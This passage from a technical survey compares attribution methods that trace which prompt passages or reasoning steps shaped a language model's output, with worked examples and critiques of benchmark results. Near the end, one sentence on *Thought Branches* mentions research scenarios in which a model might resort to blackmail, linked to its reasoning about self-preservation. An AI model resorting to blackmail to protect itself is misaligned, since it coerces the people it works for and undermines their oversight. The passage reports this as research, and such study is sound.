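Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove less important passages from HotpotQA prompts, then had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than removing passages according to a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations.

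### Evidence for any phrase

AT2 averages attention over a target span. Ding and colleagues instead find evidence for each token and then combine it, so that a reader can ask about any phrase. They average the attention weights over the heads of one layer just above the middle of the model. For each response token, they keep the two document tokens with the highest weights. The evidence for a phrase consists of all the document tokens kept for its tokens, and if a document token appears more than once, its weights are added together. They then drop any evidence token with no other evidence token next to it, which removes most attention sinks.

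For "five new beams", the result might look like this, with each word counting as one token:

| Response word | Two highest document words | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| "five" | "$400,000", "costs" | 0.12, 0.08 |
| "new" | "beam", "one" | 0.05, 0.04 |
| "beams" | "beam", "beams" | 0.10, 0.06 |

The program keeps "one beam costs $400,000", with a total weight of 0.39, because the words are adjacent. It drops "beams", which stands alone in the sentence about rust. It also gives the budget sentence no credit, although "five" depends on it as much as on the price. Two words per token can be too few when a word combines several facts.

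Another problem with looking at one word at a time is that the model computes its attention for a word before it has written the rest of the sentence. In the earlier example about a company's earnings, the model writes "one" before "in 2012", so the attention for "one" has little to distinguish the two years. The dependency parser solves this by adding the evidence for the other words in the same fact, including "2012".

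Ding and colleagues tested the method on two human-labeled datasets, QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN, and also measured the log-probability drop from deleting the chosen passage. These are the results with Qwen2 7B, with the QuoteSum figure first in each pair:

| Method | Correct passage, % | Log-probability drop | Milliseconds per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 79.4 / 70.9 | 4.08 / 2.39 | 23 / 265 |
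| Attention with parser | 93.3 / 84.6 | 6.17 / 3.48 | 54 / 427 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 80.4 / 67.1 | 5.85 / 3.47 | 85 / 539 |
| Gradients | 71.3 / 64.5 | 5.70 / 3.47 | 2,922 / 7,214 |
| Best possible passage | | 6.41 / 4.03 | |

Without the parser, attention agreed with the human labels better than gradients did, but the passages it picked had less influence on the model. Testing against human labels alone would therefore have ranked the two methods in the wrong order by influence. With the parser, attention was best on both measures, though its lead in log probability on VERI-GRAN was only 0.01. Its clearest advantage over gradients is speed, as it was 54 times faster on QuoteSum and 17 times faster on VERI-GRAN, where the gradient method needed three GPUs instead of one.

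Ding and colleagues got much of the parser's benefit from a simpler rule, which uses the evidence for the whole sentence around the target span. This raised accuracy to 92.5% on QuoteSum and 79.9% on VERI-GRAN. The parser matters more when one sentence combines facts from different passages.

Because the attention weights of closed models aren't available, Ding and colleagues also tried explaining one model's answers with another model's attention. Using Llama 2 to explain Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum gave a drop of 6.18, compared with 6.17 for Qwen2's own attention. This makes the substitution practical, but it also suggests that the method mostly finds the passage any model would be likely to use. Llama 2's attention can't show that Qwen2 wrote "Berlin" from memory rather than from the document.

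Ding and colleagues note that the answers in both datasets mostly copy wording from the documents, and that software rather than readers chose the target spans. Summaries with more rewording could be harder to attribute.

### One head from a circuit

AT2 finds useful attention heads by fitting coefficients to ablations of the input, while Basu and colleagues find them by intervening inside the model. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behavior, in this case copying an answer from a document.

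They began with 1,000 factual questions and a short text for each. In every text, they replaced the true answer with a similar but false one. One text, for example, placed Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so a model that answered "New York" must have used the text. They then tested each component in four steps:

1. Run the model on the question and text, and record its answer.
2. Run it again with an unrelated subject and answer, such as a text about Big Sur in California.
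3. Copy one component's activity from the second run into the first, and keep the other components as they were.
4. Measure how improbable the original answer becomes.

Replacing about ten heads together made the answer very unlikely. When the model answered from memory, more than 30 heads were involved, and the two sets had little overlap.

Basu and colleagues' attribution method, AttnAttrib, uses a single attention head. They chose one that copies from the text and concentrates its attention on few tokens. For each generated token, AttnAttrib selects the sentence containing the text token this head attends to most, then ranks the selected sentences by that attention weight. On several sets of questions with short answers, it outperformed using gradients, searching for similar sentences, and asking the model to name its evidence.

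To test longer answers, they had models write extractive summaries of news articles and answer questions with whole sentences from Wikipedia, using 1,000 examples of each task. They removed the attributed text and measured the relative change in the log probability of the response R:

change = |log p(R | original) − log p(R | shortened)| / |log p(R | shortened)|

AttnAttrib consistently produced larger changes than the other methods. In one example, a model explained that the phrase "Bob's your uncle" may have arisen after Robert Cecil appointed his nephew Chief Secretary for Ireland. Without the attributed passages, the model wrote only that Cecil had "appointed someone as the conclusive one".

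This is good evidence that the method works for long copied answers, but the test has some weaknesses. Because it uses the absolute value, text whose removal makes the response more probable gets as much credit as text whose removal makes it less probable. The comparison also left out ablation methods such as ContextCite, which choose sources by their effect on the response's probability.

Accuracy was lower when a question required several facts. With Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, a measure that combines precision and recall fell from 0.59 for one-step questions to 0.51 for two steps and 0.43 for five. Basu and colleagues recommend using multi-step questions to search for a new circuit. A head that finds copied words would probably also have trouble with "five" in the bridge summary, since the documents never mention that number.

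### Adding curvature to gradients

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes in the input, whereas removing a token is a large change. Suppose the score depends on one number x through f(x) = 4x − 2x², and x is 1 with the token and 0 without it. Removing the token lowers the score from 2 to 0, but the slope at x = 1 is zero, so the plain gradient attributes no influence to the token.

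The second derivative measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. Here it is −4, and adding it gives the right answer:

f(0) = f(1) + f′(1)(0 − 1) + ½f″(1)(0 − 1)² = 2 + 0 − 2 = 0

Integrated Gradients would also get this case right because it follows the whole path from 0 to 1. But it can fail if its path runs through a region where the score is flat.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine curvature with attention and ablation. For input token i and target token t, their score is

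Attr(i → t) = Mᵢ,ₜ × (0.5 Sᵢ,ₜ + 0.5 Iᵢ,ₜ)

- M follows attention from token i to the target through all the layers and takes the size of the value vectors into account.
- S estimates curvature from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the target's log probability.
- I is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token i.

The Hessian is too large to compute in full. With 1,000 tokens and 4,000 numbers per token, it would have 16 trillion entries. HETA multiplies it by random vectors, which gives an estimate without forming the full matrix.

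This estimate includes only the curvature within each token's own numbers, so it misses interactions between tokens. In the toy model that multiplies two inputs, the curvature for each input alone is zero, and all the curvature comes from the interaction between them. Curvature also doesn't help in flat regions, even though Pramanik and colleagues motivate their method with one. Their example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where both the slope and the curvature are zero. In such regions, only the ablation term I can show an effect.

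For a target span of K tokens, HETA adds up the scores for each one:

Attr(i → span) = Σₜ Mᵢ,ₜ × (0.5 Sᵢ,ₜ + 0.5 Iᵢ,ₜ)

The computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to K. A plain gradient needs only one backward pass for a whole sentence, but HETA can't use this shortcut because it takes the absolute values of the curvatures and multiplies them by a different M for each target token before adding. If a source has curvature 3 for one target token and −3 for the next, separate calculations give a total of 6, while a single calculation for the sum would give 0.

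Pramanik and colleagues reported the following time per example and peak memory on one A100 graphics processor. The cheaper version simplifies the Hessian and processes the input in overlapping windows of 512 tokens:

| Model | Input tokens | Full HETA | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.31 s, 24 GB | 0.18 s, 16 GB |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 1,024 | 0.46 s, 53 GB | 0.25 s, 32 GB |
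| Phi-3, 14 billion | 1,024 | 0.52 s, 47 GB | 0.28 s, 30 GB |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion (curvature in six layers only) | 2,048 | 2.36 s, 75 GB | 1.24 s, 50 GB |

The version that requires less computation lowered the score on a deletion test by only 0.03 for each model, for example from 0.61 to 0.58 for GPT-J. But windows can miss long-distance influences, which matter most in long texts.

If each example has one target token, explaining all 670 tokens of a 500-word report with GPT-J would take about five minutes, or under three with the faster version. The real time may be much longer. As described, the method masks every input token in a separate run, and a single A100 can't run a model of this size about 1,000 times in half a second. The paper also gives identical times for GPT-J with 512 and 1,024 tokens. These timings are more useful for comparing versions of HETA than for planning.

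The accuracy results need similar caution. One measure subtracts the share of credit on irrelevant text from the share on the evidence, so it can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values of up to 5.1 for HETA. On a more standard deletion test with GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT, a 2024 method, 0.54 for ContextCite and 0.52 for Integrated Gradients. HETA's lead over the next best method is small and takes a lot of extra computation.

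Curvature also seems to be the least important of the three parts. Full HETA scored 0.81 in a test of how well its scores matched labeled evidence. It scored 0.72 without curvature, 0.69 without the ablation term, and 0.64 without the attention term. Two language models had labeled the evidence, so this test measures support more than influence.

### Compared with ablation

These methods differ from ContextCite most in what they need before they can explain a new response:

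| Method | Access to the model | Cost for a new response | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a given response | At least 32 forward passes | None |
| AT2 | Attention weights of all heads | Less than half a forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes |
| Attention with parser | Attention weights of one layer, possibly from another model | About half a forward pass, plus parsing | Choosing a layer |
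| AttnAttrib | Attention weights of one head | Almost nothing if saved during writing | Finding the head |
| HETA | Attention weights and second derivatives | Grows with the number of target tokens | None |

AT2 learns coefficients for the attention heads of one model, so it must be trained again for each new model. AttnAttrib's head must also be found again for each model, since it is in layer 18 of Vicuna but layer 52 of Llama-3-70B. Finding it may not take much data, because Basu and colleagues found almost the same components in Llama-3-8B with 200 questions as with 1,000.

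AT2 has the best evidence for explaining thousands of responses from one open model, since it matched ablation on two models and on both summaries and questions. ContextCite is simpler for an occasional explanation and probably takes less compute overall.

The methods also fail in different cases. When a model answers from memory, ablation correctly gives the document a score near zero, while AttnAttrib can still attribute the answer to it. AT2 might make the same mistake, because its coefficients stay the same whether or not the model used the information a head attended to. Leave-one-out, however, gives no credit to a fact that appears twice, while a head can give weight to both copies. The two approaches work well together because attention can quickly identify a few candidate sources, and deleting them, first one at a time and then all at once, shows whether they mattered.

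Attention from the target span to the documents, like other direct links, can miss influence that passes through the generated prefix, such as the effect of a beam's price on sentence 3 of the bridge summary. AT2 can score earlier sentences of the response as sources, but it doesn't trace those sentences back to their own sources. FlashTrace and DeltaTrace try to do this.

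## Tracing influence through text the model has already written

In the bridge summary, the price of a beam affects sentence 3 only through the "five" in sentence 2, so direct links between the documents and sentence 3 don't show its influence. This happens very often with reasoning models, because their answers mostly repeat conclusions from their own notes.

Pan and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a puzzle in which a model has to follow a chain of variable assignments (X₁ is some number, X₂ = X₁, and so on) scattered through unrelated text. Qwen3-8B solved the puzzle both when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the input's share of the attribution fell from 19% to 7%, and the recovery rate for the relevant input tokens fell from 26% to 9%.

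The smaller share is not itself an error, because the answer does depend mostly on the notes. The fall in recovery is more worrying, because recovery ranks only the input tokens and can't fall just because credit moves from the input to the notes. The ranking of the input tokens must have changed too, perhaps because the few tokens that still have a direct link to the answer are not the ones that started the reasoning. Pan and colleagues used a single example here, so the exact percentages mean little, but the problem is easy to reproduce on paper.

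### Adding up all the paths

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), builds an influence graph of the prompt and the response. It works in four steps:

1. Apply an existing attribution method to each generated sentence, and score every prompt sentence and every earlier generated sentence.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide the scores for each generated sentence by their sum, so that its incoming weights add up to 1.
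4. Multiply the weights along every path from a prompt sentence to the target sentence, and add up the products.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes three:

- p1: "The recipe uses 200 grams of flour for four people."
- p2: "Eight people are coming."
- g1: "That is 50 grams of flour per person."
- g2: "Eight people therefore need 400 grams."
- g3: "Weigh out 400 grams for your eight guests."

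After step 3, the weights might be:

| Generated sentence | From p1 | From p2 | From g1 | From g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 1.00 | 0 | | |
| g2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| g3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

By direct links alone, p2 is three times as important to g3 as p1. But p1 also reaches g3 through g1 and g2, which contributes 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Adding its direct link of 0.05 gives p1 a total of 0.69. For p2, the direct link contributes 0.15 and the path through g2 contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for a total of 0.31. The recipe, p1, now ranks first, which makes sense because the 400 grams come from it. The totals add up to 1 because all the credit is traced back to the prompt.

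For a long response, software can do this for all sentences at once. Let A be the table of weights, with one row and one column for every sentence. Multiplying A by itself gives the weights of all two-step paths, A³ gives those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because influence runs only from earlier sentences to later ones. To explain a span of several sentences, Walker and Ewetz add up their rows.

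They tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods and compared it with adding up only the direct links. On maths problems with distractor sentences, CAGE improved attribution coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Most of the gain came from methods that mask or replace sentences. For example, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with simple masking and Qwen3-4B, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with Integrated Gradients and Llama-3-8B.

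The gains on RISE and MAS were smaller but more consistent. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the maths problems, by 16% on average, and in all 40 comparisons on multi-step questions and a fact-listing task, by 11% on average. Adding the indirect paths therefore seems to help whatever the underlying method, though by less than the headline figure.

In the fact-listing task, a model had to list three of the five facts in its prompt. CAGE's attributions for the second and third facts listed also gave credit to the first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already written to avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but the first fact would also get credit if the model had merely copied the format of its first line.

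### What the weights leave out

Making the weights add up to 1 removes information about the size of the original scores. If deleting one prompt sentence lowers the log probability of a generated sentence by 2 and deleting another lowers it by 1, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33. If the drops are only 0.02 and 0.01, the weights are the same. When a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, CAGE still divides a full unit of credit among whatever is in the prompt. A user would have to look at the original scores to see that nothing in the prompt mattered much.

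Multiplying weights also assumes that a sentence passes on its influences in the same proportions to every later sentence. This can fail, as it does for sentence 2 of the bridge summary. In the earlier calculation, deleting the budget sentence lowered the log probability of sentence 2 by 5.6, and deleting the price sentence lowered it by 2.0, so the budget would get a weight of 0.74 and the price 0.26. But sentence 3 uses only the "five" from sentence 2, and the same deletions lowered the log probability of "five new beams" by 1.5 and 1.8, which would give the price the larger weight, 0.55. Smaller segments would solve this but would make the graph much larger.

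Walker and Ewetz say that CAGE is an abstraction and does not describe the model's internal computation. They drop negative scores because multiplying positive and negative numbers along many paths makes the totals unstable and lets influences cancel out. In their tests, keeping negative scores or leaving the weights unnormalized made the explanations clearly less faithful. Without negative scores, however, CAGE can't show that a sentence in the prompt made the response less likely.

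### Explaining thousands of tokens at once

An influence graph of tokens instead of sentences would require a separate attribution for each generated token, so a 5,000-token response would need 5,000 attributions. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this by treating a whole span of tokens as one target.

It relies on a simple property of attention. Through one attention head, a target token i receives aᵢⱼvⱼ, the attention weight times the value vector, from each source token j. The vector depends only on the source, so for a target span S it can move outside the sum:

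Σᵢ aᵢⱼvⱼ = (Σᵢ aᵢⱼ) vⱼ, with i running over the tokens in S

Software can therefore add up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and then multiply the source's vector by the total just once. Suppose a source has the vector (3, 1), and the three target tokens in a span give it weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The weights sum to 1.0, so the source contributes (3, 1) to the span. In a real model the vector has thousands of numbers, and the span may have thousands of tokens, so this saves a lot of computation.

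FlashTrace next measures how much of the span's own representation this contribution accounts for. If Y is the sum of the target tokens' vectors and Z is the contribution of one source, the score is

score = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖)

where ‖Y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in Y. If Y is (4, 2) and Z is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 2 = 4. A source that contributes (−1, 1) gets a score of 0, because removing it would leave (5, 1), which is no smaller than Y. FlashTrace normalizes these scores within each layer and adds them up over all heads and layers.

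FlashTrace is fast because it combines the target tokens before computing the score. Information Flow Routes (IFR), a 2024 method that uses the same kind of score, computes it for each target token and then takes the average. IFR can't combine the tokens first because taking absolute values is not linear. In FlashTrace, two target tokens with opposite vectors can cancel out in the sum, but Pan and colleagues did not see this harm their results.

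With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while IFR, the most efficient alternative tested, took over 38 minutes, more than 130 times as long. This advantage depends on a long target. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096-token contexts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7. AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backward through the model's layers, took 2.6 seconds but was far less accurate, with a RISE score of 0.232 against 0.025 for FlashTrace (lower is better).

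Storing the attention weights takes a lot of memory. With a model of 4 billion parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, FlashTrace used 35 gigabytes. Recomputing the weights layer by layer reduced this to 13 gigabytes but took 42% longer.

### From the answer to the notes to the prompt

To trace influence through the model's notes, FlashTrace runs more than once. The first pass divides the credit for the answer between the prompt and the notes. The second pass takes the notes as its target and weights each of their tokens by the credit it received in the first. Notes that received little credit therefore have little effect on the result. The second pass takes no more computation than the first, because software can multiply the attention weights by these token weights before adding them up.

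If w₀ and w₁ are a prompt token's scores in the two passes and ρ₀ is the share of credit that went to the notes in the first pass, the token's final score is

w₀ + ρ₀w₁

Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the notes, and the second gives 30% to the prompt and 70% to earlier notes. The prompt then receives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37% in total. The other 63% is still assigned to the notes. More passes could trace it further, whereas CAGE follows every path to its end.

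Pan and colleagues call each additional pass a hop and use one by default. These are their results on MoreHopQA with different numbers of hops (lower is better):

| Additional hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The FlashTrace paper describes the first additional hop as a significant improvement, but the table hardly supports this. MAS improves by 2%, and RISE gets slightly worse. IFR scored 0.146 and 0.228 on the same questions, so FlashTrace was already well ahead of it without any hops. At least on this dataset, most of FlashTrace's lead seems to come from treating the span as a whole.

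The test may also be poorly suited to showing what a hop adds, because it measures the probability of the notes and the answer together. Masking a prompt sentence that shaped only an abandoned line of reasoning lowers this combined probability, even though the sentence didn't affect the answer. A test that measured only the answer's probability but kept the notes in place could miss prompt sentences that influenced the answer through the notes, since the model could copy the answer from them.

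Following each note token separately, instead of treating the notes as one weighted target, gave slightly better results (RISE 0.116, MAS 0.193) but took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace's approximation loses some accuracy, which may be acceptable for finding the right part of a prompt.

Explaining the whole answer also helps FlashTrace. When Pan and colleagues targeted only the last token, recovery on HotpotQA fell from 38% to 16%.

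Pan and colleagues report two weaknesses in FlashTrace. When many tokens each contribute a little, it spreads the credit so thinly that important ones can drop out of the top ranks. It can also give formatting and connecting words too much credit. In such cases, they recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to the relevant region. Most of their tests of long texts used contexts of only 1,024 tokens, so there is little direct evidence about book-length prompts.

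### Two runs and signed scores

FlashTrace measures how much of a source's representation reaches the target, which is not the same as what would happen without the source. Its scores also can't be negative. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a measured change. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with all the sources masked, and scores the same response both times:

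ΔF = log p(target | original prompt) − log p(target | sources masked)

It then divides ΔF among the source tokens by working backward through the model. Ordinary gradients can't do this exactly, because a derivative describes only very small changes. DeltaTrace replaces each derivative with a secant slope, the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input:

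slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

A toy model shows why this works. It has one internal number a, computes h = a², and outputs a score F = 0.5h. When both source tokens are masked, a is 1. In the original run, the first token adds 3 and the second subtracts 1, so a is 3. From the masked run to the original run, h rises from 1 to 9 and F rises from 0.5 to 4.5, so ΔF is 4.

The derivative of a² at a = 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 12 in h. The secant slope is (9 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 4, which gives the correct rise of 8. Multiplying the secant slope by 0.5 gives 2, the slope for the final score. The first token gets 3 × 2 = 6 and the second gets −1 × 2 = −2. These sum to 4, the measured change, and the negative score shows that the second token lowered the final score.

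Attention needs an extra rule because the attention weight and the value it multiplies both change. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 5, so that their product rises from 0.2 to 3.0. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity's two values. The change in weight accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the change in value for 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which add up to the full increase of 2.8. FlashTrace instead uses only the attention weights from the original run, so it can't give a token credit for redirecting the model's attention.

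Because the scores are additive, software can sum them for a sentence or document without running the model again. Masking all the sources together also helps with facts that appear twice. If the price of a beam is in two documents, both copies are missing from the second run, so ΔF includes the loss and DeltaTrace has to assign it somewhere. A score of 1.2 doesn't mean that deleting that token alone would lower the log probability by 1.2, because all the other sources were also missing from the second run.

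DeltaTrace follows influence through the response without additional hops. The generated words are the same in both runs and receive no credit, but the model's internal numbers at those positions differ because the model computes them from different prompts. The backward calculation traces these differences back to the prompt.

This covers only part of the influence that CAGE and FlashTrace trace. If the target is sentence 3 of the bridge summary alone, the word "five" is in the prefix in both runs, so masking the price hardly changes the score and DeltaTrace has almost nothing to distribute. If the target is the whole summary, the price gets credit for making "five" probable in sentence 2. Explaining the whole response avoids the problem but doesn't show which prompt sentences led to sentence 3.

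### Seven methods compared

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released, again with Qwen3-8B. Besides having the best RISE on most of the 13 tasks, DeltaTrace had the best MAS on 11. The table shows its results against FlashTrace on seven of them, with the FlashTrace figure first:

| Task | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) | Evidence found, % |
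|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.068 / 0.072 | 0.163 / 0.118 | 46 / 67 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.113 / 0.145 | 0.194 / 0.201 | 40 / 47 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.352 / 0.429 | 0.427 / 0.605 | 8 / 14 |
| Look up 8 values of one key | 0.183 / 0.116 | 0.248 / 0.172 | 20 / 25 |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 / 0.028 | 0.128 / 0.100 | 75 / 85 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.349 / 0.232 | 0.446 / 0.332 | |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 / 0.070 | 0.205 / 0.155 | |

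FlashTrace had the best RISE on all three tasks with several keys, even though DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence. FlashTrace's lead grew with the number of keys, which could matter for reports because they often combine many separate facts.

On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found every supporting fact for 41 of 48 questions and FlashTrace for 36. IFR also found them all for 41 and AttnLRP for 42, so the newer methods aren't always better. On the variable puzzles, Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens, and DeltaTrace still found 88% of the relevant text on average, compared with 77% for FlashTrace. The answers in these puzzles were evidently still connected to the prompt strongly enough for the calculation to trace the connection.

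Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, in which many layers replace ordinary attention with a running memory that the model updates at each token. DeltaTrace had a better RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks and a better MAS on 12. It took about as long as FlashTrace with one hop (11.4 and 12.2 seconds in total for 16 examples with Qwen3-8B), so accuracy is a better reason than speed for choosing between them.

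### How reasoning steps affect one another

A reader may care more about the reasoning than the prompt, for example when looking for the step that introduced an error. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (June 2026) describes AttriCoT, which estimates how much each step affects every later one. Wei and colleagues call this local causality because it concerns one particular text, not others the model might have written.

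AttriCoT removes each segment of the prompt and response in turn. After each removal, a single run of the model gives the average log probability per token of every later segment. Removing sentence 2 of the bridge summary, for instance, would show its effects on sentences 3 and 4 at the same time. AttriCoT then fits a linear surrogate model, like ContextCite's, for each output segment t:

average log probability of t = Σₛ wₛₜvₛ + cₜ

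As before, vₛ is 1 if segment s is present and 0 if it is removed. The weight wₛₜ is the influence of s on t, and cₜ is a constant. With one removal per segment and no penalty on the weights, this fit returns the leave-one-out differences. It becomes useful with additional runs. In one version, Wei and colleagues also removed random pairs of segments, which doubled the number of runs but improved the results only slightly.

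The weights measure direct effects because the rest of the text stays in place. CAGE with simple masking starts from almost the same table of weights, but Walker and Ewetz multiply the weights along paths to trace influence back to the prompt, while Wei and colleagues study the table itself.

They compared AttriCoT with a masking method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much removing a sentence changes the model's predictions for all possible next tokens, not just the ones it wrote. They also asked language models, including one with 120 billion parameters, to rank the earlier steps by importance. To test a ranking, they removed the highest-ranked segments and measured the drop in log probability, so a larger area under the curve is better. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

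| Method | Llama-8B trained by DeepSeek | Qwen-14B trained by DeepSeek | Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| *Thought Anchors* masking | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best ranking by a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

AttriCoT beat the *Thought Anchors* method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes narrowly. The test favors AttriCoT somewhat, because both measure the log probability of the original words. More strikingly, the language models' own rankings did poorly. A step that looks important even to a very capable reader may have had little influence on what the model wrote next.

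Dependence on the prompt was high at the start of the reasoning, fell until roughly 20% to 40% of the way through, and rose again to a peak between 50% and 80%. This peak came later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that models return to the question to check an answer they have just found, though they haven't yet confirmed this. Whatever the cause, people designing an attribution method can't assume that the prompt matters less and less as the response goes on.

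The influence of the steps themselves was nearly constant through the middle of the reasoning, and the models differed mostly at the beginning and end. In two of the four models, the last steps had less influence than earlier ones on the school maths problems but more on logic puzzles and general knowledge questions. A rule such as "explain only the last few steps" would therefore work for some models and tasks and fail for others.

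### Conversations with tool calls

AI agents ask the user questions, call outside programs (tools) and restate what the tools return, so a fact may pass through several messages before it reaches the final answer. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces these paths one message at a time.

In one example, an airline agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Direct attribution gives the highest score to the message just before it, in which a tool confirms that the booking has been cancelled but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the statement to an earlier message in which the agent had decided that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's statement about a health problem and a tool result with the insurance details. The agent had found these details using a user ID that the customer gave near the start of the conversation.

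Tokengeist works with any attribution method that scores sentences. Each message takes the score of its best sentence, and the tracer keeps the three highest-scoring messages. What it does next depends on who wrote them:

- A message from the user or the system prompt counts as an original source, and the trace stops there.
- A message from the agent becomes the next target, and the tracer looks for its sources.
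- A tool result leads to the agent's request for it, and the tracer then looks for the sources of that request.

Tokengeist traces back at most eight steps. At each message, it then drops any link whose score is below 85% of the highest score there.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 685 conversations from two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. They measured source recall, the percentage of original sources that a method finds, and Edge F1, which combines precision and recall for the links between messages. The table shows results before and after adding the recursive search:

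| Collection and scoring method | Edge F1 | Source recall, % |
|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, attention of Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 → 72.1 | 34.6 → 92.6 |
| TauBench, attention of Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 → 52.5 | 18.6 → 89.1 |
| ConFETTI, text similarity | 26.7 → 37.4 | 58.5 → 80.7 |
| TauBench, text similarity | 10.3 → 14.7 | 39.8 → 76.5 |

With the two best attention-based methods, source recall rose from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models. A search that visits more messages will find more sources, so the gain in Edge F1, which penalizes wrong links, is better evidence. Text similarity scoring, which doesn't use the model's internals, also finds most of the original sources when applied recursively, but it usually identifies the wrong route to them.

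The automatic link from a tool result to its request accounts for little of the improvement in source recall. On TauBench, adding only this link raised recall by at most 4 percentage points, while the full search raised it by 33 to 71. The search helped most when information had passed through several messages. Direct attribution had an Edge F1 below 35 in these cases, while Tokengeist reached 70. When a claim combined several sources, Edge F1 rose from 23 to 52.

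It is less certain that Tokengeist measures influence. GPT-4.1 took part in the TauBench conversations, but the attention weights came from smaller open models, so they show where another model finds the relevant information, which may not be what GPT-4.1 used. To address this, Tang and colleagues also had the smaller models rewrite the agent's messages and then explained the rewritten messages. The recursive search still scored clearly higher, with an Edge F1 of 83.0 against 52.5 on ConFETTI when Llama was used. But they could include only the cases where the rewritten conversation still contained the whole chain of sources, 291 of 493 on ConFETTI and 398 of 3,099 on TauBench.

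Several language models also produced the reference answers by labeling the chains of sources. The human authors reviewed a sample of 100 and settled the roughly 1% of cases in which no two models agreed closely, so the results show how well Tokengeist matches a careful reading of the conversation. When Tokengeist goes back through an agent's message, it explains the whole message and not only the part that mattered, the same weakness CAGE had with sentence 2 of the bridge summary.

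### Keeping the reasoning or writing it again

These methods hold the model's text fixed, except for the rewritten conversations in Tang and colleagues' study. They explain how the words in the text depend on one another, but they don't show what the model would have written if a source or step had been missing. To find that out, a researcher has to resample, or have the model write the rest of the text again, usually many times.

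The two approaches can give very different results. Deleting the price of a beam hardly affects sentence 3 while the bridge summary is held fixed, but a new summary written without the price would probably not say how many beams the city can afford or that one has to wait. CAGE and FlashTrace try to account for this difference by passing credit through "five", but they assume that influence travels this way and don't check what the model would do without the price.

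*Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) argues that one fixed text is inadequate for studying causes, because a model could have produced many different lines of reasoning. Resampling everything after a given point shows how that point changes the range of outcomes. For example, in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did. Editing the reasoning by hand had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. One likely reason is that the model would not have written the edited text itself.

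Redundancy also causes problems when the text is fixed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that removed or changed one reasoning step and kept the rest. These experiments revealed little about which steps mattered, and the paper suggests that the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Leave-one-out has the same problem when a fact appears in two documents.

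Resampling doesn't remove this difficulty, because a model may write the deleted step again in other words. Macar therefore measures a step's resilience, the number of times the model has to resample before the step's content disappears, and then how its absence affects the outcome. *Thought Anchors* addresses a related problem, which is that the earlier reasoning sometimes leaves the model so little choice that nearly every new sentence resembles the original. Comparing the original with all the new sentences can then overstate the original's importance, so the paper also compares it with only those that differ in meaning.

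Even a perfect resampling test may not identify the step a reader is looking for. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. A strong enough model reaches the right answer when it resamples from any step, so no single step is necessary. But a reader who wants to know where a particular line came from is asking about the steps the model actually wrote. Resampling is more informative for problems at the edge of a model's ability, where one step can determine whether the model succeeds.

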